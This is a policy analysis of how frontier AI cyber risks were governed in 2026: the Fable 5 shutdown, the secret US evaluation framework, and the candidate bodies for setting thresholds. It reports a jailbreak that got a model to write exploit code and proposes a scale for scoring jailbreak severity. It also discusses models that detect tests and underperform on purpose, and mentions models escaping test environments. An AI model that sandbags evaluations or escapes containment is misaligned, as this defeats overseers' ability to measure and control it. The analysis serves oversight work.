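Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small number of Project Glasswing partners could use it, for defensive work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one.

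The government learned of Amazon's report. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from both models, wherever they lived. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026).

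The department had used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. Officials have applied these controls to encryption software for decades, but the Atlantic Council notes that they normally target particular uses, such as developing a weapon. In this case, a whole class of users lost access to a working product.

Anthropic objected the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the government had given it only verbal evidence, that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. In Anthropic's later, fuller tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit code, which Anthropic's statement of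 12 June had not mentioned.

This is good evidence that the Amazon technique gave attackers little they didn't already have, although it comes from the company with the most to lose. It is less reassuring about the next technique, because somebody got past the safeguards within three days of launch and officials could reasonably have worried about what else people would find. The government did not publicly identify a specific threat. An unnamed senior White House official described the order to Politico as "a last resort", which the administration used only after spending hours trying to get Anthropic to cooperate.

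On 14 June, security specialists led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, asked the government in an open letter to lift the controls. SC Media counted 126 signatures (*100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*), and Axios reported nearly 150 two days after the letter came out (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* (2026) argues that checking whether code is secure is a defensive skill, and that any model needs it to write secure code. It asks that any regulation be based on scientific evaluations, come from a democratic rule-making process, give companies time to fix problems, and go no further than public safety requires.

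Some people who work in security criticized the letter. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, said its statements "contradict each other". They do conflict somewhat, because if other models can do the same work, losing Fable 5 hurts defenders less than the signatories suggest.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Because the two sides negotiated in private, these terms give the next company little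 guidance.

The Commerce Department did not act under section 3, and the classified threshold wasn't due for another seven weeks. Even a finished threshold might not have helped much, because it concerns what a model can do, while the dispute was about whether the model's safeguards had failed.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to partners the government approved. This was the first time an American AI company had received such a request before a launch. OpenAI released the model to about 20 companies the next day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). The administration then agreed to a broad launch, which took place on 9 July.

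Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. But the company also said that such a process shouldn't become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and other users, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result a licensing system in all but name. It argues that the action against Anthropic two weeks earlier was an implicit threat to every other developer. Nobody has shown that officials threatened OpenAI, but the company had just seen a competitor lose its main product in an evening, so refusing would have been a large risk.

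A normal licence at least comes with written conditions. In *What Should Be Done* (June 2026), the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank friendlier to the administration's technology policy, argued that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. The agencies had not yet finished the framework that was supposed to specify this.

### The unpublished framework

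On 3 August, the White House announced that the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline. The framework covers how developers deal with the government, including the terms of the 30-day access and the role of trusted partners. The order classifies the tests and the threshold, but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

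The next day, officials went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details, and that nobody outside knew whether allied governments could be trusted partners.

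Later in August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but didn't name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Access to all models would go further than section 3, which provides for early access only to covered models.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued four government bodies on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It wanted the framework, the names of the participants and the legal basis for the reviews, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). Semafor reported that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework.

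The lawsuit led to an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported by early November that the administration was still declining to hand over key documents. No release had been reported by early December. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

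### Reasons to keep a test secret

The order doesn't explain why the tests are classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* mentions a White House argument that there are legitimate reasons to protect parts of the evaluation, but officials have said little about it publicly. They could make two good arguments for classification.

One reason to keep the test secret is that developers can train a model for a test they have seen. On this test, a developer may want a low score, because a high one brings a review and perhaps a delay. Suppose the agencies published the payroll range and used it as their test. A developer could train its model to fail whenever it recognised that network. The score might fall from 40 to 10 per cent, while an attacker using the model on a similar network would still succeed 40 per cent of the time.

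The other is that a realistic test can reveal methods and targets. If the NSA's tests used unpatched flaws, publishing the tests would show foreign governments which flaws the agency knew about and give criminals a chance to exploit them before they were fixed. A test network modelled on a real power company could reveal that company's weaknesses to attackers. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks showed how much damage leaked NSA material can do.

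Both arguments are strong for the tasks themselves, but much weaker for the other material the government has kept back, such as a confidentiality agreement and the rules for choosing trusted partners. Publishing those documents wouldn't help a developer train a model to pass the tests, and it wouldn't reveal any exploits.

### What outsiders can't do

A company that can't see the threshold has trouble planning. If the developer in the payroll example knows only that its model succeeds in 40 per cent of attempts, it can't tell customers whether to expect the model in March or in May. Companies in regular contact with officials can ask them about it. Others find it hard even to decide whether to take part, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) objects that open-source developers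 were largely left out of the preview. The presence of smaller companies at the August meeting weakens this objection a little, but a start-up that wasn't invited still has no published threshold to consult.

Outsiders also can't check whether the tests are any good. If the agencies' threshold were success in half of all attempts, and they gave each model ten attempts, a model whose true success rate is 40 per cent would still reach the threshold by luck about 37 per cent of the time. With 100 attempts, that would happen about 3 per cent of the time. An outside statistician could spot this problem from the number of attempts alone, without seeing the tasks, but that number is part of a classified process.

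Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains more broadly that the public won't learn the criteria, the partners or the reasoning behind any decision. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could show favouritism by approving a company in which his family had invested and holding back its competitor. It presents this as hypothetical, but the present secrecy would make such a case hard to detect.

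Contesting a decision is even harder. Anthropic could argue about Fable 5 because it had seen the Amazon report and could repeat the work on other models. If the NSA told a developer only that its model was over the threshold, the developer would have nothing to repeat. The order allows the agencies to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so some companies may get a fuller explanation, but a hospital deciding whether to rely on the model probably won't.

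Outsiders may also have lost another source of information. Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### Public criteria and secret tasks

The Atlantic Council proposes a compromise in which some technical details stay classified but the criteria for restricting a model are public. The criteria would cover which capabilities trigger a review, how serious a problem must be to count as an emergency, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. (The same article would also give the lead role in evaluation to CAISI instead of the NSA.)

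The table applies the two arguments for secrecy to each part of the American system.

| Material | Status in early December 2026 | Could a developer train for it? | Would it reveal methods or targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and solutions | Classified | Yes | Yes |
| Number of attempts, computing budget, whether safeguards are on | Classified | Not without the tasks | Hardly |
| The threshold | Classified | Only in general terms | Only if it names particular systems |
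| Terms of government access | Unclassified, unpublished | No | No |
| How officials and developers choose trusted partners | Unpublished | No | No, though the partners' names might attract hackers |

On this reading, only the tasks clearly need to stay secret. Developers already publish their own thresholds. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers zero-day exploits for hardened systems, and an attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that. Irregular already publishes scores for CyScenarioBench but keeps its networks private. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a related NIST project, a platform that will grade models on exclusive data.

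In the payroll example, a public criterion might be that a model, with its safeguards off, takes over a defended company network from outside in at least 50 of 100 attempts. The agencies would keep their own test network secret, but the developer could build one that fits the description and estimate whether its model meets the criterion. It would be difficult for the developer to train the model to fail only on a secret network it has never seen, and training it to fail on company networks in general would make it less dangerous, which is what the agencies want. However, some agents can tell that they are in a test, so a developer could still train a model to underperform whenever it detected one.

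A larger difficulty is that the two ranges might not be equally hard. The same model could succeed in 40 per cent of attempts on the developer's range and 65 per cent on the government's. The agencies could reduce this problem by publishing an older, widely available model's score on the secret range. If that model scored 20 per cent there and only 10 per cent on the developer's range, the developer would know that its own range was too hard and that a score of 40 per cent should not reassure it. Outsiders would also need assurance that the secret tasks matched the public description. Independent reviewers with security clearance could check this, and the agencies could publish old tasks after replacing them and once the flaws in them had been fixed.

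The Fable 5 dispute is a harder test for the compromise. The Atlantic Council thinks published criteria would have clarified whether Amazon's finding justified the shutdown, but they would have done so only if they covered failed safeguards as well as capability. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same model underneath, so a rule about capability alone would have treated them identically from the first day. The government would also have needed a rule for how serious a bypass must be. The industry had no agreed measure of severity, although Anthropic and several other companies have started drafting one.

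If the rule had been that officials act only when a bypass gives attackers something no other available model gives them, Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been the central evidence, and CAISI could have repeated that comparison. If any bypass had been enough for officials to act, Anthropic would have lost the argument, but it would have known the risk before launch and might have released the model to fewer people.

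The Atlantic Council also wants a written finding before any emergency order, notice to Congress within 48 hours, and automatic expiry after 30 days unless officials produce new evidence. The 30-day limit wouldn't have helped Fable 5's users, who got the model back after 19 days. The written finding would have mattered more, because Anthropic could have answered it in the first week.

Public criteria do take longer to revise than a classified test, which the agencies can change without telling anyone. The delay matters because models can saturate a cyber benchmark within months. Keeping the tasks separate from the criteria solves part of this problem. The NSA could replace its secret network with a harder one, leave the public rule as it was, and publish the older model's score on the new network so that developers could adjust their own.

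## Should a standards body, a security agency or a regulator set the guidelines?

If the NSA keeps its test tasks secret and the public gets to see the criteria, somebody still has to write the criteria. A standards body knows how to measure, a security agency knows the attackers, and a regulator can punish companies that ignore the result. Six tests help to compare them:

- Access to models: can the body test a model before release, with the safeguards off and enough time?
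- Knowledge of real attackers: does it know what criminals and foreign governments can already do, so that it can tell what a model adds?
- Independence: does it rely on the companies it judges, or gain from a particular answer?
- Openness: can outsiders read its reasoning and check its work?
- Speed: can it revise a document before new models make the old one useless?
- Power to enforce: what happens to a developer that ignores it?

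No body is likely to do well on all six criteria, because some of them conflict. Companies show more to a body that can't punish them, and intelligence agencies know a lot about attackers partly because they keep quiet about it. The criteria that matter most also depend on whether the guidelines are setting thresholds or deciding what gets published. Knowledge of attackers and power to enforce matter most for thresholds, because a threshold is useless if it doesn't reflect real harm or if developers can ignore it. Openness and independence matter more for publication, because whoever writes the rules decides what everyone else may learn about the companies.

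### CAISI and UK AISI

Developers already let CAISI test their models. In the spring of 2026 it agreed to test unreleased models from Google, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, has a similar agreement with Anthropic. Cybersecurity Dive reported that a task force at CAISI lets officials from across the government join the tests, including in classified settings. CAISI can therefore learn about attackers from the intelligence agencies without being an intelligence agency itself. The Atlantic Council considers CAISI more transparent than the NSA because it tests under public agreements.

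But CAISI has no authority to restrict a model. The Atlantic Council also describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director, although Chris Fall held the title that spring. If CAISI published a strict threshold, a developer could stop cooperating, and CAISI would lose the access that made it a good choice to write the guidelines.

The centre's independence is also open to question. NIST describes it as industry's main point of contact in the government, and also gives it the job of guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The centre could still test honestly, but a European official would have some reason to wonder whether a lenient threshold came from the evidence or from trade policy.

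Devin Lynch, a former White House cyber official, said CAISI would have to publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". NIST has since taken down its press release about the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

The best reply to the complaint about authority is that one body can write a reference document and another can enforce it. The International Network voluntarily based its advice on NIST's AI 800-2, and a regulator could also adopt a CAISI document. This works better for test methods than for thresholds, because a developer loses little by reporting its scores properly but could lose months of sales by accepting somebody else's threshold. NIST can also be slow. By December 2026, AI 800-1 had been in its second draft for almost two years.

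UK AISI is more open and publishes many of its results, including the report on its own agents' attacks. Its results also reach people who can use them. On 1 December, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded to the news that two models had solved Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the centre called this "a significant step up in cyber capability" and told organisations to reduce what they expose to the internet. The centre's own post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, says that AI's progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations.

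That advice was for defenders, though, and did not restrict the models' developer, so AISI has the same weakness as CAISI. Some people might also object to AISI writing rules for safe testing a few months after its own tests went wrong. That objection would be stronger if AISI had hidden the incident.

Either institute could write the technical half of a threshold, which would specify how well defended the test network is, how many attempts the model gets, and whether its safeguards are on. But being good at testing doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much harm is tolerable, because that isn't a measurement problem. Both institutes are strong candidates to set guidelines for publication, since they handle harnesses and attack records themselves and have to report results to the public. They would be well suited to writing a cyber version of the STREAM checklist.

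### The NSA and the National Cyber Security Centre

Security agencies collect evidence on how many attackers there are and what they can already do, which testing a model can't show. The NSA can compare an exploit written by a model with those foreign governments use, and it can test models against unpublished flaws. It can also move fast, since the June order gave it and its partner agencies 60 days to set up their tests.

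As with any classified test, outsiders have to take the result on trust. *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, by Rosen and O'Brien, collects comments from several of the institute's researchers. Theo Bearman sees no apparent role for independent evaluators, and doubts that government staff alone can keep up with the number of new models. O'Brien wants the tests to cover models that companies build only for their own use, because companies often keep their most capable models internal for a long time and never release some of them.

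The government could fix these problems without replacing the NSA, but the agency would still have a conflict of interest. It attacks computer systems as well as defending them, so a model that is dangerous in a criminal's hands may be useful to the NSA. The agency could still choose a sensible threshold, but it has a reason to keep the evidence private.

Britain's experience suggests that a security agency doesn't have to be so secretive. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and it publishes a good deal, including *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of AI-enabled threats up to 2028. In September, one of its technology chiefs, Dave Chismon, argued in public that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

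In November, the centre's chief executive, Richard Horne, said he expected more attacks because AI can find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale, not because it has created new ways to attack (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). If Horne is right, developers who concentrate on zero-days when setting thresholds should give more weight to a model that can break into thousands of badly maintained systems through old flaws.

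Officials also said at the time that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. A fact like that could bring the two analysts in the earlier example closer to agreement, and an agency that tracks attacks is well placed to notice if exploitation catches up.

The NCSC is more open than the NSA, but outsiders still can't check the secret intelligence behind such an assessment. Its warnings are also mainly for organisations that need to defend themselves. They are useful evidence for setting a threshold, but someone else would have to set it.

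A security agency is a worse choice for deciding what to publish. Its officials will get the blame if criminals use a harness they approved, while few people will notice research that a refusal prevented. But the agency may be the only body that knows whether a harness would give criminals anything new. One option is to give it 30 days to object in writing and let the evaluator publish if it doesn't. In the payroll test, the NCSC might object to releasing the harness but have no reason to object to publishing the score.

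### The EU AI Office

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had powers over AI developers that none of the other four bodies has. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Office can ask companies to restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, says the Office can also obtain access to models, run its own evaluations and require companies to reduce risks. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

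The office has begun to use these powers. After the summer's escapes, OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily. The office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). CAISI could only have accepted the documents or made another voluntary request.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes the Commission's reply that it had so far only sent requests and was assessing the answers. Even if an investigation opened in December, it would come more than four months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

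A fine alone may not change a company's behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer has yearly sales of $40 billion, so its maximum fine is $1.2 billion. Ignoring a threshold would let it release a model three months early and earn an extra $1 billion. If it expects a 50 per cent chance of the maximum fine, the expected fine is $600 million, which still leaves an expected gain of $400 million. The power to take the model off the European market is a much bigger threat.

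#### Does the law reach a test?

The office's power to act on these incidents is disputed because they happened during testing. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* says that the Act does not apply to research, development and prototyping before a model's release. The relevant recital, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also exempts "product-oriented research, testing and development" until a company puts the model into service or places it on the market.

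Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) made the disagreement public. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the lawyer Barry Scannell told Euronews that the EU AI Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Scannell thought it was a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service if the agent escaped from a test.

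An unnamed Commission official agreed that the office wouldn't enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, and said this had happened with Hugging Face, which has EU customers. The Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaking from a laboratory.

Scannell's argument is more convincing on ordinary testing, because the recital mentions testing by name and an accident doesn't obviously amount to a launch. The Commission has a stronger case when a company already has the model on the market. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run, so the company may owe duties about how it tested that model earlier.

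The Commission could also argue that a company puts a model into service when its own staff use it for everyday work. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. This matters for the Hugging Face case because OpenAI found that the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model it used only internally. If OpenAI used that model to write software as well as to run experiments, the research exemption looks weaker. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product law and its main concepts concern putting things on a market.

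The dispute matters much more for safe testing, and for powerful models that companies don't release, than for thresholds. A cyber threshold mostly takes effect when a company wants to release a model, and nobody doubts that the Act covers a model on sale in Europe.

#### Power without enough expertise

The office has other weaknesses. It isn't an intelligence agency, and Benifei says the Commission must give it more resources, technical expertise and political backing. It has turned to outsiders for help. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about who should be allowed to test models, and its *Call for participants* seeks experts on embedded evaluations.

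A legal duty to share information doesn't guarantee that companies will share it either. Soares reports that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required on an incident in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company threatened with a market ban can say it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He suggests that regulators spell out the remedies they could require, such as cutting off internet access until the company solves the safety problem.

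The EU AI Office could borrow expertise more easily than CAISI or AISI could gain legal power. It could take its test conditions from CAISI or AISI and its information about attackers from national security agencies. When developers justify their own tiers of cyber risk under the EU Code of Practice, the office could refuse any tier weaker than a common minimum, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do. The office would help less with publication. It can make companies tell it more, but the public would still see only the Code's edited summaries.

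### Dividing the work

Since each body lacks something that another has, several people have proposed splitting the job. The Atlantic Council would have CAISI evaluate models and CISA supply data on threats. Under its plan, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, would restrict a model only if CAISI had made a written finding. The Council wants Congress to put these roles into law because a president can easily undo an executive order.

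Under this plan, the bureau would have needed a finding from CAISI before ordering the Fable 5 shutdown. Anthropic later reported that CAISI had a favourable view of the safeguards. If CAISI already held that view at the time, the bureau would have had no basis for its order.

The plan has a weakness that the Atlantic Council doesn't discuss. The commerce secretary oversees both CAISI, which makes the finding, and the bureau, which acts on it. A secretary who wanted to restrict a model could pressure CAISI to produce the finding. A law protecting CAISI's director from dismissal would help, as would publishing the finding.

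The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if that information can lead to a ban. It therefore recommends review criteria that don't depend on what companies volunteer. That is sensible, but CAISI would then need a legal right to test models, which its present agreements don't give it.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. The law would give evaluators good access and the government strong power to enforce.

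The obvious objection is that a developer is proposing the rules for developers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to an earlier essay of Amodei's, asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow down. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the proposals have had a chilly reception outside the company. But outside testing and a government veto aren't self-regulation, and they would bind Anthropic too. Suspicion about the details is more reasonable, because a requirement that costs every company $50 million a year would be a nuisance to Anthropic but could put a start-up out of business.

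Officials with the power to block training would also need a different kind of threshold, because they can't run a model on a cyber range before it exists. They would have to forecast its ability from smaller models, the planned computing power, or early versions tested during training. A forecast is less certain than a test result, and a wrong one could stop a harmless model.

The United States may already have part of what a compulsory system needs. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out that any workable one would need a government benchmark for dangerous models, which Executive Order 14409 sets up. Congress could keep the NSA's benchmark and attach legal consequences to it. That would be quick, but companies would face penalties under a threshold they can't see.

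One bill in Congress would instead give the job to the Department of Energy. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create an evaluation programme there and require developers of advanced models to take part. The department runs the national laboratories, which have long experience of classified work. Christopher Covino, a researcher quoted by Rosen and O’Brien, says the laboratories have the expertise and facilities to test AI defences for industrial systems. They would be better suited to judging an attack on a power station than to deciding what a university may publish about a hacking harness.

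The arrangements would have different effects on thresholds and on publication:

| Arrangement | Thresholds | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| UK practice: AISI tests, the NCSC advises defenders | Developers keep their own | AISI decides what to release from its own tests |
| Atlantic Council plan | Public criteria, first from the Commerce Department and then in law | More open than the NSA's process, with some technical details still classified |
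| Amodei's plan | Compulsory, and could apply before training ends | More outsiders see the evidence, but the public needs a separate rule |
| NSA benchmark with legal force | Compulsory but secret | Very little |
| Energy Department bill | Compulsory tests, with the department as the main judge | Depends on how much the department classifies |

The Atlantic Council's plan and Amodei's also apply at different times. The Atlantic Council wants officials to show "broad, ongoing harm" before they suspend a model that people are already using. Nobody has used the model in the payroll example yet, so CAISI could not show such harm, however often the model reached the database. Amodei's plan would let the government act earlier, based on a prediction of harm. A law could combine the two by setting a threshold for test results before release and requiring stronger proof to withdraw a product afterwards.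 A developer would then have a strong incentive to get its model through the first check quickly, because the government would find it much harder to remove the model later.

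## Could companies, independent researchers or an international body set them?

Neither Amodei's plan nor the Atlantic Council's is law, and much of what evaluators use today comes from outside government. Developers wrote their own frontier safety frameworks, academics helped build ExploitBench, and Irregular runs tests for the companies whose models it judges. Any of them could write reference guidelines, as could a group of governments or a body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The same six criteria apply to them as to the government candidates: access to models, knowledge of attackers, independence, openness, speed and power to enforce.

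### The Frontier Model Forum

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to the industry-funded Frontier Model Forum. These companies can test their own models at any point in training without asking anyone. They also see criminals misusing their products, and they share what they learn through the Forum's private channel. They know much less about attackers who download a model and run it on their own machines, as the Toronto team did with its worm.

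The Forum's executive director set out its position in testimony to a House subcommittee in June, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026). Meserole said new cyber tests should start from realistic attackers, and that evaluators need expert-led exercises and uplift studies as well as automated tests. The Forum would rather strengthen the existing channels between companies and government than build new institutions. It has a policy against lobbying, so Meserole didn't ask for any particular law.

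The Frontier Model Forum doesn't have to hold a public consultation before it publishes. Its *Publications* page lists a report on cyber thresholds in February and a brief in July on testing for cyber and weapons risks in several languages. But when six competitors write a document together, they tend to record what they already agree on. In *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), for example, the Forum explained why developers use different methods but didn't choose one.

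Meserole's testimony also shows why people worry about the conflict of interest. He told Congress that the latest models' abilities were "on trend" and should not have surprised anyone. He cited, among other evidence, a forecast that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 87 per cent in early 2026. Mythos Preview scored 93 per cent, which he called only slightly higher, but that means it failed 7 per cent of the tasks, about half the predicted 13 per cent. The benchmark also tests ordinary software repair. On Epoch AI's index, which is built from cyber benchmarks, the model was about seven months ahead of trend.

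Meserole had better support for his view on finding flaws, where Epoch AI also saw little proof of a jump. He also wanted the trend to be taken as a warning. Still, an association funded by developers has an interest in the less alarming interpretation, and a threshold leaves a lot of room for such interpretations.

The non-profit Future of Life Institute thinks the companies are too easy on themselves. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers' safety practices, says that company frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. A common document from the Forum could set the thresholds, but an agreement among six companies wouldn't make the audits independent.

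### Scoring a jailbreak

The companies have made more progress on the narrower problem of rating how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began work on a common measure after the Fable 5 shutdown. Quartz (2026) named Amazon, Microsoft and Google as collaborators, along with other Project Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak that started the dispute, so at least one participant had recently been on the other side of it.

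Anthropic published a draft called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | It adds nothing | It produces expert-level work, or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on | One software flaw | A wide range |
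| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack | A lot | Very little, because the model does most of the work |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted person is keeping it secret | It is already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is level 0. Assessors can raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had produced a dangerous new flaw in software that millions of people use.

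Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021, and a jailbreak that led a model to find it before anyone else knew about it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would be level 0, because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

This rule would have helped Anthropic in June. If the company was right that older models could find the same flaws and write the same exploit code, the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing new and would have been rated level 0. That rating may well be correct. But Anthropic lost its product in the dispute and has drafted a measure under which it would probably have won, so a government would want somebody else to check the comparison with other models.

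Comparing a jailbreak with current tools has the same drawback as comparing a model with current tools. If five developers release equally capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one model scores low because it adds little to what the other four offer. Assessors could avoid this by also reporting the gain over a fixed set of older tools.

A different measure could rank the same jailbreaks in a different order. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* counts how many models and companies a technique affects, which it calls the "blast radius". By that count, a technique that gets only textbook material from ten models would rank above one that gets new browser exploits from a single very strong model. Anthropic's capability gain measure would reverse that order. Anthropic's emphasis is better for cyber risk, because an attacker needs only one model that can do the job.

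Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked for criticism. It also opened a programme for security researchers to report cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Ferreira (2026) reported on 10 November, in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System that security staff use to rank software flaws. The proposed system grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which are close to three of Anthropic's four axes. A Forum standard could also cover OpenAI and Meta, which Quartz did not name as collaborators on Anthropic's draft.

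The measure could partly settle when to act, because it would give officials and developers a common scale for failed safeguards. They would still have to decide how capable a model has to be before the safeguards matter.

### A self-regulator for the industry

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a more ambitious plan. In July, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. The regulator would be modelled on FINRA, the body through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised the president against such a body.

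The draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, and the three companies went ahead without it. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed reports that the companies hoped to launch the Authority by early 2027, with no government oversight. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

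The lack of government oversight matters a great deal because FINRA's power to fine brokers or bar them from the industry comes from federal law. Most firms that deal with the public have to join FINRA, and a government agency supervises its rules. Nobody has explained what the AI Authority could do to a member that ignored it, or what would stop a member from leaving.

The Authority's membership is also a problem. According to The Information's account of the plan, relayed in Chinese by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, Meta and many developers of openly available models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though the standards could apply to them later. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry, because it would help decide which models need an assessment. The working group also hadn't decided whether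 the Authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI.

Competition law could also get in the way. Meserole asked Congress for clearer guidance on what security information companies can share under antitrust rules. Sharing news of a threat is fairly easy to defend, but if three competitors agree on when to withhold a product, a rival or a customer could call it collusion, even if their reasons are good.

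The Authority could reasonably write the rules for safe testing, where its members share the same interests and have the most experience. It would be poorly suited to setting thresholds until someone outside the three companies could reject its figures.

### Independent researchers and testing firms

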